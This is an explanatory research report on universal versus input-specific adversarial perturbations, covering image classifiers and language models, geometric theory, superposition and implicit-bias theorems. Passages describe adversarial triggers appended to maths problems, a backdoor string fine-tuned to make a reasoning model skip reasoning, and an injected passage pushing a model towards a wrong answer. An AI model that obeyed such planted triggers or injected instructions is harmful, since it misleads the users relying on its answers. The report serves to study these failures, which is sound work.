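# Input-agnostic and input-specific adversarial failures as evidence about how models generalize

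## What separates an input-agnostic failure from an input-specific one

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Researchers have studied such inputs since about 2013, at first in image classifiers (programs that assign a label such as "panda" to a picture) and later in language models. Many alterations work only on the input the attacker computed them for, but some work on most inputs. Those that work on most inputs cannot depend on much about any particular one, so several researchers have taken them as a clue to what a model has learned in general, though there is dispute about how good a clue they are.

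An attacker with access to an image classifier can compute a faint pattern of pixel changes that makes it mislabel a photograph of a panda it had labeled correctly, although the photograph looks the same to a person. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) uses this standard illustration. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) reported in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that classifiers often give the wrong label with high confidence. To attack a photograph of a bus, the attacker would have to compute a new pattern. By contrast, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, computed one faint pattern per network and added it, unchanged, to 50,000 photographs they had not used to compute it. This changed between 78% and 94% of the labels, depending on the network.

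### One change per input, or one change for most inputs

Write k(x) for the label that a classifier gives to input x, and ‖v‖ for the size of a change v. For images, size usually means ordinary Euclidean length over all the pixel values, or else the largest change to any single one. The two situations then differ in the order of their quantifiers:

- **Input-specific:** for almost every x there is some change r, with ‖r‖ ≤ ξ, such that k(x + r) ≠ k(x).
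- **Input-agnostic, or universal:** there is some change v, with ‖v‖ ≤ ξ, such that k(x + v) ≠ k(x) for most x.

In an input-agnostic failure, one fixed change fools the model on most inputs, whereas in input-specific failures the change can be different for each input. The fixed change also gives an input-specific failure on each input it fools. But a model could in principle fail on every image under a change tailored to that image, while no fixed change fooled it on more than a handful.

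Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues define "most" with a probability. A vector v is universal if ‖v‖ ≤ ξ and P(k(x + v) ≠ k(x)) ≥ 1 − δ, where x is a random draw from the distribution of natural images. Here ξ limits the size of v, and δ is the largest share of inputs that v may leave unaffected. The probability P(k(x + v) ≠ k(x)) is called the fooling rate. Papers measure it on test images kept separate from the base set (the inputs on which an attacker optimizes v), because a vector can fool the images it was fitted to without fooling new ones.

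Both ξ and δ are choices. Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) say in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* that no natural cutoff makes a perturbation universal. Their procedure shows why, since a base set of one image yields an ordinary input-specific perturbation, and enlarging the set makes the perturbation gradually more universal. *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (2025), a study of networks that analyze tissue images, similarly grades its attacks by scope, with one perturbation for a single tissue patch, another for a whole diagnostic class, and another for nearly any image.

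In language, a trigger can be called input-agnostic even if it fails on most inputs. Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, attacked reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer. They began with input-specific rewrites of mathematics problems, making up to 20 attempts per problem, and caused DeepSeek V3 to fail on 574 of the 1,618 problems it had solved. About 114 of these rewrites also fooled the stronger DeepSeek R1. From those, they extracted three sentences that can be added to any problem, including the remark that cats sleep for most of their lives. On a sample of 225 problems, the three sentences together raised R1's error rate from 1.5% to 4.5%.

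These triggers are "query-agnostic" in the sense that they can be attached to any query, but R1's error rate with them stays below 5%, far from a fooling rate of 80%. The cat sentence may do even less by itself. According to the abstract, it more than doubles the chance of an error. But if the results table numbers the triggers in the same order as the list of examples, the sentence doesn't increase errors on R1 and multiplies them by only 1.24 on a smaller model trained on R1's outputs.

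In the same study, Rajeev and colleagues ran into a problem that image researchers mostly avoid. A small enough ξ guarantees that an altered picture of a panda still shows a panda, but adding a few words to a text can change the correct answer, and then a changed output is not an error. When they checked by hand the rewrites that had fooled R1, only about 60% had kept the meaning of the original problem. For text, then, a "small change" has to mean something like a short string that doesn't change the correct answer, and a person has to check that the answer is still the same.

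### Across inputs, across models, and towards a chosen answer

Success across inputs differs from transfer, which is success on a model other than the one originally attacked. The literature often conflates the two. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) describes universal perturbations as misleading "multiple inputs and models", and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues called their vectors doubly universal because they also partly transferred to other networks.

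A recent experiment has transfer without any fixed change. Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026), in *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*, trained an auxiliary network to produce a different perturbation for each image, aimed at one source classifier. On 9,085 test images the source classifier failed 2,336 times. Other classifiers of the same architecture also failed on 82% to 91% of those 2,336 images, and classifiers of a quite different architecture on 73% to 81%. The authors call this "cross-model" universality and are careful to add that each perturbation still depends on its input. (The percentages flatter transfer somewhat, because they include images that the second model would have got wrong anyway. One of the target models misclassifies 22% of the clean images.)

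A fixed vector that fools one network on most images is evidence about that network's geometry. When a perturbation made for one network also fools others trained independently, it reflects something the networks share, most likely their training data. In this report, "universal" always means across inputs, not across networks.

Attacks also differ in aim. An untargeted change only has to alter the label, and the fooling rate measures how often it does. A targeted change has to produce one chosen output, and the attack success rate is the share of inputs on which that output appears. This rate needs a baseline, because with ten equally common classes, a change that does nothing already scores about 10%. An attack can also transfer to another classifier when the aim is untargeted but fail to transfer when it is targeted. In the transfer experiment just described, even classifiers of the same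 architecture gave a different wrong label from the source on 37% to 48% of their shared failures.

### What the size of a universal perturbation measures

An image with d pixel values is a point in a d-dimensional space. A classifier divides that space into labeled regions, and the decision boundary is the surface where regions with different labels meet. Changing an image's label means pushing its point across this boundary. The shortest push meets the boundary at a right angle, just as the shortest path to a wall does, and its direction is the boundary normal for that input. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) reviews the field from this geometric perspective.

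An input is close to the decision boundary in a few directions and far from it in most others. If the boundary is roughly flat, random noise must be about √d times as large as the smallest label-changing perturbation before it changes the label. Here d is the number of input dimensions, which is in the hundreds of thousands for a photograph. Whether a universal perturbation exists depends on whether different inputs are close to the boundary in the same directions.

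Suppose n inputs each lie at distance 1 from the boundary, and treat the boundary near each one as flat. Let u₁, …, uₙ be the unit normals, each pointing from an input towards the boundary near it. A vector v moves input i at least as far as the boundary when uᵢ·v ≥ 1, and scaling v up slightly ensures that the input crosses. The minimum size of a universal perturbation is the length of the shortest v that meets all n conditions.

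If all the normals coincide, v = u₁ meets every condition and has length 1. Adding a thousand more inputs of the same kind would not require a longer v.

If the normals are mutually orthogonal, v must have a component of at least 1 along each of n perpendicular axes. By Pythagoras, ‖v‖² ≥ n, so the shortest common vector is u₁ + … + uₙ, with length √n. That length is 10 for a hundred inputs and 100 for ten thousand. Covering only 80% of the inputs reduces it by only about 11%, to √(0.8n).

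If two normals are opposite, u and −u, the conditions are u·v ≥ 1 and u·v ≤ −1, and no vector v of any length meets both.

Real cases fall between identical and orthogonal normals. Suppose every pair of normals has the same cosine c, where c = 1 means identical and c = 0 means orthogonal. The shortest common vector then has length √(n / (1 + (n − 1)c)). For a thousand inputs and c = 0.1, the length is 3.1, compared with 31.6 in the orthogonal case, and it never exceeds 1/√c, about 3.2, however many inputs are added. A cosine of 0.1 would seem negligible in a comparison of two inputs, but over a large dataset it keeps the length bounded, while the length for orthogonal normals keeps growing.

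The size of a universal perturbation, relative to the size needed to fool the inputs one at a time, therefore measures how far the model reuses one direction. *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) adds two complications. The first is sign. In a linear model with two classes, the boundary is flat and all its normals lie on one line, so reuse is at its maximum. But inputs on opposite sides of the boundary need opposite pushes, so a fixed vector fools at most half of them when the classes are balanced, a rate that would look mediocre on a thousand-class problem. The paper's theorem therefore counts an input as fooled if either v or −v changes its label. The second complication is that the normals may span several dimensions. If they lie close to a subspace of m dimensions, a vector with length of order √m fools most inputs in this sense,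 no matter how many inputs there are. For a linear classifier with L classes, m is L − 1.

The other complication is that real decision boundaries are curved. In deep networks, m is larger than the number of classes, and a flat-boundary model then allows only universal perturbations much longer than those found in practice. The 2017 analysis attributes the difference to curvature, because the boundary curves towards many inputs along the same directions. A small universal perturbation is therefore evidence of shared geometry, but what inputs share may be the curvature of the boundary rather than its normals.

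### Shortcuts and non-robust features

None of this explains why a model would have such a boundary. Nearly every proposed explanation involves two concepts from the study of training data.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. Its toy example is a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these data perfectly well: classifying by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by position. The network learned to use position, so it did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the layout changed.

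Geirhos and colleagues (2020) arrange decision rules as nested sets. Some rules fit the training data, some of those also work on new data of the same kind, and only some of those keep working when conditions change in ways the intended rule would survive. Shortcuts are the rules that pass the first two tests but fail the third. A network that detects cows by the grass under them has learned a shortcut. So has a pneumonia detector that learned to recognize which hospital took the X-ray, in part from a metal token visible on the scan. Geirhos and colleagues stress that these models do generalize, but show "a failure to generalise in the intended direction". People decide which direction is intended, because the data do not settle it. Geirhos and colleagues are more cautious about adversarial examples, which they call "at least partly" a consequence of shortcut learning.

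The term non-robust feature comes from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019), which defines a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels y of +1 or −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is at least some positive ρ, meaning that it correlates with the right answer. It is robustly useful if the correlation stays positive after an adversary makes the worst permitted change to every x. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust, because a small perturbation can remove or reverse its correlation with the label. Unlike the grass under the cow, a non-robust feature may still predict the label well in new places and new lighting, as long as nobody tampers with the input.

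The definition of non-robust features takes the worst shift inside the average, as E[inf y·f(x + δ)], so the adversary may choose a different δ for every input. It doesn't imply that a single δ works for all of them. With a linear feature and two balanced classes, a fixed shift moves f by the same constant everywhere, which pushes one class towards error and the other away from it and leaves the average correlation unchanged. Non-robust features are therefore mainly an account of input-specific failures, and even that account is contested. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes their usefulness, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes a class of "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots of one particular set of weights and use no feature of the data. Only experiments can settle how much of the account carries over to universal perturbations.

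### Five explanations and what each predicts

A fixed string or pattern that works on a large share of inputs could do so for at least five quite different reasons.

An input-agnostic failure could come from a shortcut in the data. The string contains something that appeared alongside the target answer during training, and the model relies on that association whatever else the input contains. If so, it should be possible to guess working strings from training-set statistics, without access to the model. The string should also transfer to other models trained on the same data, and it should stop working on a model retrained without the correlation. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) found results that fit this explanation well on a task where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Their trigger words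 were also words that the dataset associates with particular labels. On a reading-comprehension task, simple word associations accounted for only part of the effect.

Alternatively, training may have produced a shared direction that corresponds to no regularity in the data. Fitting the weights could align the boundary normals of many inputs as a by-product. If so, a shared perturbation should need to be much less than √n times as large as an input-specific one, and it should not resemble anything recognizable. Size alone can't distinguish this explanation from a data shortcut, because a model that relies on one strong shortcut also reuses one direction. Researchers can test between the two by changing the training procedure or architecture while keeping the data fixed. The vulnerable direction should change if the training procedure produced it and stay the same if the data did.

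If a model has an internal bottleneck, meaning one narrow component that many computations pass through, then anything that controls that component controls the output largely regardless of context. Strings that look unrelated should then produce the same change inside the model. Suppressing the component should stop all of them from working, and creating the same activity pattern directly, without a string, should reproduce the failure. Behavioral tests can't establish any of this, so testing it requires measuring and changing the model's internal activity.

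A planted or reserved symbol works because somebody trained it in, either covertly as a backdoor or openly as part of the model's input format. It should have a very high success rate, leave the model's behavior normal when absent, and have no effect on a sister model that skipped the relevant training. For example, *To Think or Not to Think* (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 to skip its reasoning when it saw an arbitrary string. The string worked in 98% of cases, and in none with the unmodified model. Average output was 16 tokens (words or word fragments) with the string and 1,567 without it. Such a result is mainly evidence of what someone put into the training set, and we can learn rather little from it about how models generalize from ordinary data.

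The last candidate explanation is obedience. If a user appends "reply only in French" to any request, a good assistant will answer in French. By the definitions above, that phrase is a short fixed string with an attack success rate near 100%, but the developers wanted this behavior, so universality alone is not a defect. If obedience explains why a string works, the string should be readable, its effect should be clear from its meaning, and paraphrases and translations should work about as well. Models that are better at following instructions should also be more susceptible, at least where nothing marks the text as untrustworthy.

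Whether following an instruction counts as a failure depends on where the instruction comes from. In a test from *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), the model gets an arithmetic problem, a marked-off passage, and a top-level instruction to ignore everything in the passage. The attacker writes the passage and might insist in it that the user wants the answer 42. A model that answers 42 has made an error, although the same words would have been a legitimate, if odd, request if the user had typed them directly.

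Even strings from the same study may cause errors for different reasons. Besides the cat sentence, Rajeev and colleagues used general advice about saving money and a question asking whether the answer might be around 175. The question raised R1's errors most. This looks like mild obedience, with the model giving weight to a suggestion from the person who set the problem. The advice about savings contains no suggestion about the answer. If it has any effect, a shortcut is a likelier explanation. Nearly every sentence in a textbook problem is needed to solve it, so a model trained on such problems may have learned to use every sentence. Retraining on problems padded with irrelevant remarks would test that guess. Using the hint about 175 is harder to call a fault, since people who ask such questions sometimes have a good reason.

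## Theories of why a model fails on a particular input

Researchers developed most theories of adversarial examples to explain input-specific failures. *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz et al., 2021) lists local linearity, high input dimension and sensitivity to noise among the usual explanations, and concludes that none extends easily to universal perturbations. That is broadly right, but the theories fall short for different reasons, and local linearity comes closer to explaining universal perturbations than the survey suggests.

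### Many tiny changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues began with a model that scores an input x by a weighted sum, w·x. Suppose an attacker may change each of the d input values by at most ε. To raise the score the most, the attacker adds ε to every value with a positive weight and subtracts ε from every value with a negative weight. The score then rises by ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|), or εmd if the weights have average magnitude m. If the attacker picked the signs at random, most of the changes would cancel, and with weights of equal magnitude the score would move by only about εm√d. A 224×224 color photograph has d = 150,528 values, and √d is about 388. Matching the signs of the weights therefore has about 388 times the effect of choosing signs at random, although both attacks change every pixel value by the same amount.

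They demonstrated this with logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, on the task of telling handwritten 3s from 7s. The model got 1.6% of clean images wrong. When the attack changed each pixel by ε = 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, the error rate rose to 99%. The attack uses the same pattern for every image, the signs of the weights, but adds it to images of one digit and subtracts it from images of the other. So a linear model has a universal perturbation, but a fixed one works on only one of the two digits because the other needs the opposite sign.

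Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though nonlinear, are still linear enough to be vulnerable to small perturbations, because engineers build them from mostly linear parts to make them easy to train. To attack a network, they computed the gradient of its training loss (the penalty for a wrong answer) at an image and moved every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. This single step made a maxout network, whose units are piecewise linear, misclassify 89.4% of handwritten digits. An ensemble of twelve maxout networks still misclassified 87.9% when the attack targeted only one member, so the errors were not specific to that network.

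In 2014, before anyone had published a universal perturbation for a deep network, Goodfellow and colleagues also concluded that perturbations should carry over from one clean input to another, because the direction of a perturbation matters more than the point where it starts. Their evidence was indirect. They followed the attack direction from a single image and found wrong labels over a wide, continuous range of ε. They also compared the maxout network with a purely linear classifier on attacks made for the maxout network. Where both failed, they gave the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. A deep network thus has a good deal in common with a linear model fitted to the same data, but this doesn't establish that its gradient at a bus resembles its gradient at a panda. In a linear model the gradient of the score is w everywhere. In a deep network it changes with the input, and linearity as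 an explanation puts no number on how much. (For some simple networks, later theorems prove that training produces one direction that works for all inputs, but that takes an argument about training.)

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) raises a more basic objection to the linear explanation. Many networks are exactly linear within each of a huge number of small regions of input space. The paper argues that if local linearity caused adversarial examples, an image and its adversarial version should lie in the same region. It found that they lay in different regions, and that the path between them crossed more region borders than a path in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the explanation's basic assumption.

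That seems too strong. Neighboring regions can have nearly equal slopes, and when Goodfellow and colleagues plotted a network's class scores along an attack direction, the plots had visibly straight stretches. But the objection does weaken the universal version of the theory. If the gradient can change between an image and its own adversarial copy, there is less reason to assume that it is the same for unrelated images.

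### Nearby errors in high dimensions

One can also use a classifier's error rate to estimate how far an input should be from the nearest error, without considering how the network is built. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) does this with Gaussian noise, which adds an independent random amount with standard deviation σ to every pixel value.

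Suppose the decision boundary near an image is flat and lies at distance D. Noise parallel to the boundary has no effect on the label, so only the component along the boundary normal counts. That component is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation σ, however many pixels there are. The error rate in noise is therefore μ = Φ(−D/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and solving for the distance gives

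D = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

For an error rate of 1%, D = 2.33σ.

The squared length of the whole noise vector is a sum of d terms that average σ² each, so its typical length is σ√d, or about 388σ for a 224×224 color image. A classifier that labels 99% of noisy copies correctly thus has an error about 167 times closer to the original than a typical noisy copy is. In three dimensions, a typical noise vector would have length 1.7σ, and the nearest error would be farther away than the noise. In high dimensions, an ordinary imperfect classifier withstands heavy noise and still fails under a tiny chosen change, though this seems strange to people who are used to three dimensions.

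Trained networks fit the calculation fairly well. For each test image, Ford and colleagues found the noise level that caused a 1% error rate, then searched for the nearest error. For most images in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the distance to that error was close to the flat-boundary prediction. For a panda photograph and one wrong label, the formula predicted an error at distance 0.246, and the search found one at 0.189.

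A cleverly curved boundary wouldn't help much. By a classical result, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, if a share μ < ½ of noisy copies are errors, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ), whatever the shape of the error region. A flat boundary attains this maximum. (The inequality concerns noisy copies, so for the clean image itself the argument still depends on the measurements.)

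*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) proved a similar result for clean data on an artificial task. The model classifies points by which of two concentric spheres they lie on, in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. A network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million new ones, but a search found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. The paper proved that for any model with accuracy p on the inner sphere in d dimensions, the average distance to an error is at most of order Φ⁻¹(p)/√d. Networks of quite different designs came close to this limit.

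*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) extended the argument to other data distributions. If a classifier assigns at most half of a unit sphere to a class, then a random member of that class is either misclassified or within ε of a point assigned to another class, with probability at least 1 − V√(π/8)·exp(−(d − 1)ε²/2). Here V is the class's peak density divided by the uniform density. With d = 500, V = 2 and ε = 0.2, the probability is more than 99.99%.

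The bound's weak point is V, which can be so large for real images that the bound guarantees nothing, because real images occupy a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values. Shafahi and colleagues illustrated this with handwritten digits, which they enlarged by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. This multiplies the dimension, but they proved that it leaves the best achievable robustness unchanged relative to the size of the image. In their experiments, CIFAR-10 photographs were also far easier to attack than enlarged digits with almost the same number of pixel values. They concluded that the data distribution matters more than dimension itself.

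Gilmer and colleagues found a similar gap on real digits. They constructed a hypothetical error region that contains 1% of the images, and the average distance from an image to this region is 6.59. For an ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance from an image to an error was only 1.3. The geometry of the data did not force errors to be that close, so their closeness was due to something about the trained network. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, also says that sphere geometry probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

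Ford and colleagues have a partial reply, since their calculation starts from errors in noise, not on clean images. Errors in noise are hard to get rid of. When they trained a network on noisy CIFAR-10 images, it reached 99.9% accuracy on the training images but only 77.5% on test images with the same noise. Here too there is an exception, a digit classifier that had undergone adversarial training, meaning training on attacked inputs, and resisted small perturbations better without generalizing better in noise. The reply also doesn't explain why the model fails in noise.

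These theorems hold for every error region of a given size, whatever its shape, so they do not constrain the direction of the errors. On the 500-dimensional sphere, an error region that covers 1% of the surface could be a single cap around a pole. Adding one fixed vector of length about 0.21 would then move roughly 99% of all points into the cap. The region could also consist of thousands of small patches scattered over the sphere. The average distance to an error would be no larger, but different points would have to move in different directions to reach one.

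Suppose 10,000 photographs each lie 2.33σ from the boundary, with mutually orthogonal normals. By the √n rule, the shortest vector that fools the model on all of them has length 233σ, which is 100 times the length needed for one photograph and more than half the length of typical noise. This vector would typically move a new photograph with an unrelated normal only 0.6σ towards or away from the boundary, so it would almost never change the label. High dimension therefore makes small input-specific perturbations unsurprising, but it gives no reason to expect a small fixed perturbation to work on unseen images.

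### Features that share dimensions

In a more recent account, a feature is a direction in the network's internal activity that represents some property of the input. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied how a network can store more features than it has dimensions, which they call superposition. The features' directions then cannot all be at right angles to one another, so the features interfere.

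Let the internal activity be h = a₁f₁ + … + a_Mf_M, where fᵢ is the unit direction of feature i and aᵢ is its strength. A later layer that reads off feature j by projecting onto its direction gets

fⱼ·h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(fᵢ·fⱼ), summed over all i other than j.

When a network represents more features than it has dimensions, the features overlap, so the reading of one feature includes small contributions from the others. The sum of these contributions is called interference. On ordinary inputs few features are active, so interference stays small, and the network can learn a threshold that suppresses it. An attacker can activate many features slightly so that their contributions all shift the reading in the harmful direction. Suppose there are 100 features in 20 dimensions, and the target feature overlaps each of the other 99 by 0.2, which is about as low as such overlaps can typically be. Changing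 each of those 99 strengths by 0.1 shifts the reading of the target by 99 × 0.1 × 0.2, or about 2. The total change in feature strengths has a length of only about 1, and the target feature's own strength stays the same.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) tested the idea on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. The rarer each feature is in the data, the more features such a network stores. Across 30 networks trained at different levels of rarity, vulnerability rose with superposition, apart from one dip where features settle into opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition. Gorton and Lewis couldn't manipulate superposition directly in ResNet18, a standard image classifier, so they used a proxy based on sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that re-express internal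 activity as a combination of a few features. The autoencoders reconstructed the activity of attack-resistant classifiers more accurately than that of ordinary ones. A strong multi-step attack also raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351. A one-step attack raised it only to 128, which fits the theory a little less well, because one-step attacks can fool ordinary classifiers too.

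Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026, first released in 2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, built a task where they could calculate the best attack exactly. Each input value is evidence for one class, the class with the most evidence is the right answer, and the network must pass everything through a bottleneck with fewer dimensions than classes. Attacks found by standard search closely matched the calculated ones, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. When the bottleneck had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

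Stevinson and colleagues then put bottlenecks into image classifiers. An attack that makes a network mistake a truck for a car also changes the scores of other classes, and they compared these side effects with the overlaps between class directions in the last layer. On the ten-class CIFAR-10 dataset, the correlation was 0.89 with a 2-dimensional bottleneck and 0.16 with a 10-dimensional one. Part of this difference is expected because the last layer computes each class score as a fixed linear function of the bottleneck's activity, so in two dimensions there are few ways to move from "truck" to "car" without the side effects that the overlaps imply. The network with the 2-dimensional bottleneck was also only 59% accurate, compared with 89% for the 10-dimensional one. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, not that it is necessary, and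 the experiments support no more than that.

The main evidence against the theory that superposition causes vulnerability comes from Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*. If the theory is right, adversarial training should reduce superposition everywhere. They estimated how many features a layer effectively uses and found that adversarial training as much as doubled that number on two-class tasks but cut it by up to 60% on ten-class tasks. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the number fell by up to half in early layers and rose up to fourfold in deep layers.

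A defender can answer that the arrangement of features matters more than their number. Gorton and Lewis found that networks with equal amounts of superposition differed in robustness, and Stevinson and colleagues say that the particular overlaps between features determine the attack. This answer is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because the theory would then be compatible with either a rise or a fall in the feature count. Bereska and colleagues warn that their feature count depends on the quality of the sparse autoencoder and is a proxy for complexity rather than a literal count.

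In the artificial task of Stevinson and colleagues, interference is the same for every input. The best perturbation for turning class j into class k is proportional to Wᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ), where W maps inputs to the bottleneck and the w's are class directions. The formula doesn't depend on the input, so one vector is best for every member of class j. But this follows from the linearity of the model, and the formula would be the same without superposition, when the class directions are orthogonal. In that case, the vector would add real evidence for class k and remove real evidence for class j, so the right answer would change along with the model's. Superposition is therefore needed for the shared direction to cause a shared error.

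In an image classifier, the overlaps in the last layer are also the same for every image, but the pixel changes needed to exploit them depend on the gradient at each image. If interference causes the failures, one fixed change to the last layer's activity should therefore mislead the network on many images of the same class. A fixed pixel pattern should do so only to the extent that the earlier layers respond to different images in the same way. Both superposition papers computed a new perturbation for each image they attacked.

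### What one failure is evidence of

An adversarial example for one photograph shows that the model's rule differs from the intended rule very close to that photograph. It also shows that a model can have such failures despite high accuracy on a test set, as the spheres network did despite making no errors in 20 million trials. A single failure doesn't establish the stronger conclusion drawn by Goodfellow and colleagues, that classifiers with excellent test scores are "not learning the true underlying concepts".

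A model can fail on a particular input because its rule has the right form but imprecise coefficients, as in one of the sphere models of Gilmer and colleagues. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid described by 500 coefficients, and it classifies perfectly if every coefficient falls within a certain range. After training on a million points, most of the coefficients were outside that range, but the deviations canceled on a typical input, and the estimated error rate was far below one in a billion. An attacker could still find errors by moving along the axes with badly fitted coefficients. An adversarial example looks much the same whether it comes from this kind of imprecision, from interference, or from a non-robust feature that the model learned from the data.

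An input-specific failure need not come from learning. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (2025) derives adversarial examples for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing from data. The existence of such a failure is therefore weak evidence about what training taught a model. The size of the perturbation needed to cause it is more informative, if there is a baseline to compare it with. If a model has a flat boundary and a 1% error rate in noise, the nearest error should be about 2.33σ away. Errors five times closer than the data require, as on the handwritten digits, point to a cause in the model or its training. Even then, a perturbation computed for one image only shows that the model is sensitive to that direction at that image. Testing it on other images would show whether the model is sensitive to it elsewhere.

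## Theorems in which training produces one adversarial direction for all inputs

Several papers since 2022 prove that ordinary training makes one family of small networks vulnerable to a single perturbation that causes wrong answers on nearly every input. The papers calculate this perturbation from the training data alone. They also construct networks that fit the same data and withstand much larger perturbations, so neither the data nor the number of dimensions makes the failure unavoidable.

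### How training leads to a maximum-margin problem

These networks have two layers. Neuron j in the hidden layer computes φ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ), where φ(z) = max(0, z) is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. The output is N(x) = Σ vⱼφ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ), and its sign is the predicted label, +1 or −1. θ denotes all the weights and biases.

Training lowers a loss, such as the sum of exp(−yᵢN(xᵢ)) over the training points xᵢ with labels yᵢ. The theorems assume gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Once the network classifies every training point correctly, scaling up all its parameters θ lowers the loss without changing any predicted label. For example, multiplying them by 10 multiplies every output by 100. The parameters therefore grow without limit, and the predicted labels depend only on their direction, θ/‖θ‖. Because the loss is exponential, the points with the smallest yᵢN(xᵢ)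 come to account for almost all of it, so training mainly raises yᵢN(xᵢ) on those points relative to the size of θ.

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, worked out where this leads. Together with a later result by Ji and Telgarsky, their theorem implies that the direction of θ converges to a stationary point of this problem:

minimize ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢN(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training point.

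"Stationary" means that the point satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, the standard first-order conditions for a constrained optimum, but it need not be an optimum. Many parameter settings classify the training data correctly, and training's tendency to reach some of them rather than others is an example of implicit bias.

The problem concerns the margin in parameter space, which is the size of the outputs relative to the size of the parameters. Robustness depends on the margin in input space, which is the distance from an input to the decision boundary. For a linear rule w·x the two margins coincide, since an input with output 1 lies at distance 1/‖w‖ from the boundary, so a shorter w means a larger distance. In a two-layer network they can conflict, because a large negative bias keeps a neuron inactive under small input perturbations but also makes θ longer.

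In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) consider a simple network with one neuron for each of d orthogonal training points in d dimensions, where each point has length √d. With biases of −1, no perturbation shorter than √d/2 changes a label. Setting the biases to 0 and halving the weights gives a second network with the same training outputs and a shorter parameter vector θ, so it is better by the parameter-space criterion. But a perturbation of length 2√2 changes its labels. For d = 10,000, that length is about 2.8, compared with a bound of 50 for the first network.

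### One vector for every training point

The main theorem of Vardi and colleagues covers m training points of length √d. Let p be the largest inner product, in absolute value, between two different points. The theorem requires that m be at most (d + 1)/(3(p + 1)), so the points must be nearly orthogonal and fewer than the dimensions. Each label must also belong to at least some fixed share c of the points. Then for every two-layer ReLU network at a KKT point, of any width, there is a vector

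z = η Σ yᵢxᵢ, with η > 0 and ‖z‖ of order at most √(d/(c²m)),

such that N(xᵢ − z) ≤ −1 for every point with label +1 and N(xᵢ + z) ≥ 1 for every point with label −1. The direction of z is the sum of the training points, with a plus sign for one class and a minus sign for the other. It doesn't depend on the width or the initial weights, so it is the same for every network that training could reach, and the perturbation transfers between them as well.

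If the points are exactly orthogonal, m can be as large as d/3. The length of z then stays bounded as d grows, even though the points are √(2d) apart. For random points, the limit on m is roughly √d, and z has length of order d^(1/4), up to logarithmic factors. For the same data, Vardi and colleagues also construct a network that no perturbation much shorter than √d can fool. It has one neuron per training point, with a bias negative enough that the neuron is active only near that point.

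This theorem concerns only the training points. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extends it to new inputs by replacing single points with clusters. The data come from k Gaussian clusters with nearly orthogonal means μ₁, …, μₖ of length √d, and all inputs in a cluster have the same label. The number of training points may far exceed the number of dimensions, but the training set must include points from every cluster. With high probability, every KKT network then classifies new inputs correctly, and a single vector proportional to Σ yⱼμⱼ changes its classification of nearly all of them. The vector's length is at most of order √(d/k) if each label has a fixed share of the clusters. Frei and colleagues also prove that another two-layer network classifies the data correctly and withstands any perturbation of length up to √d/8.

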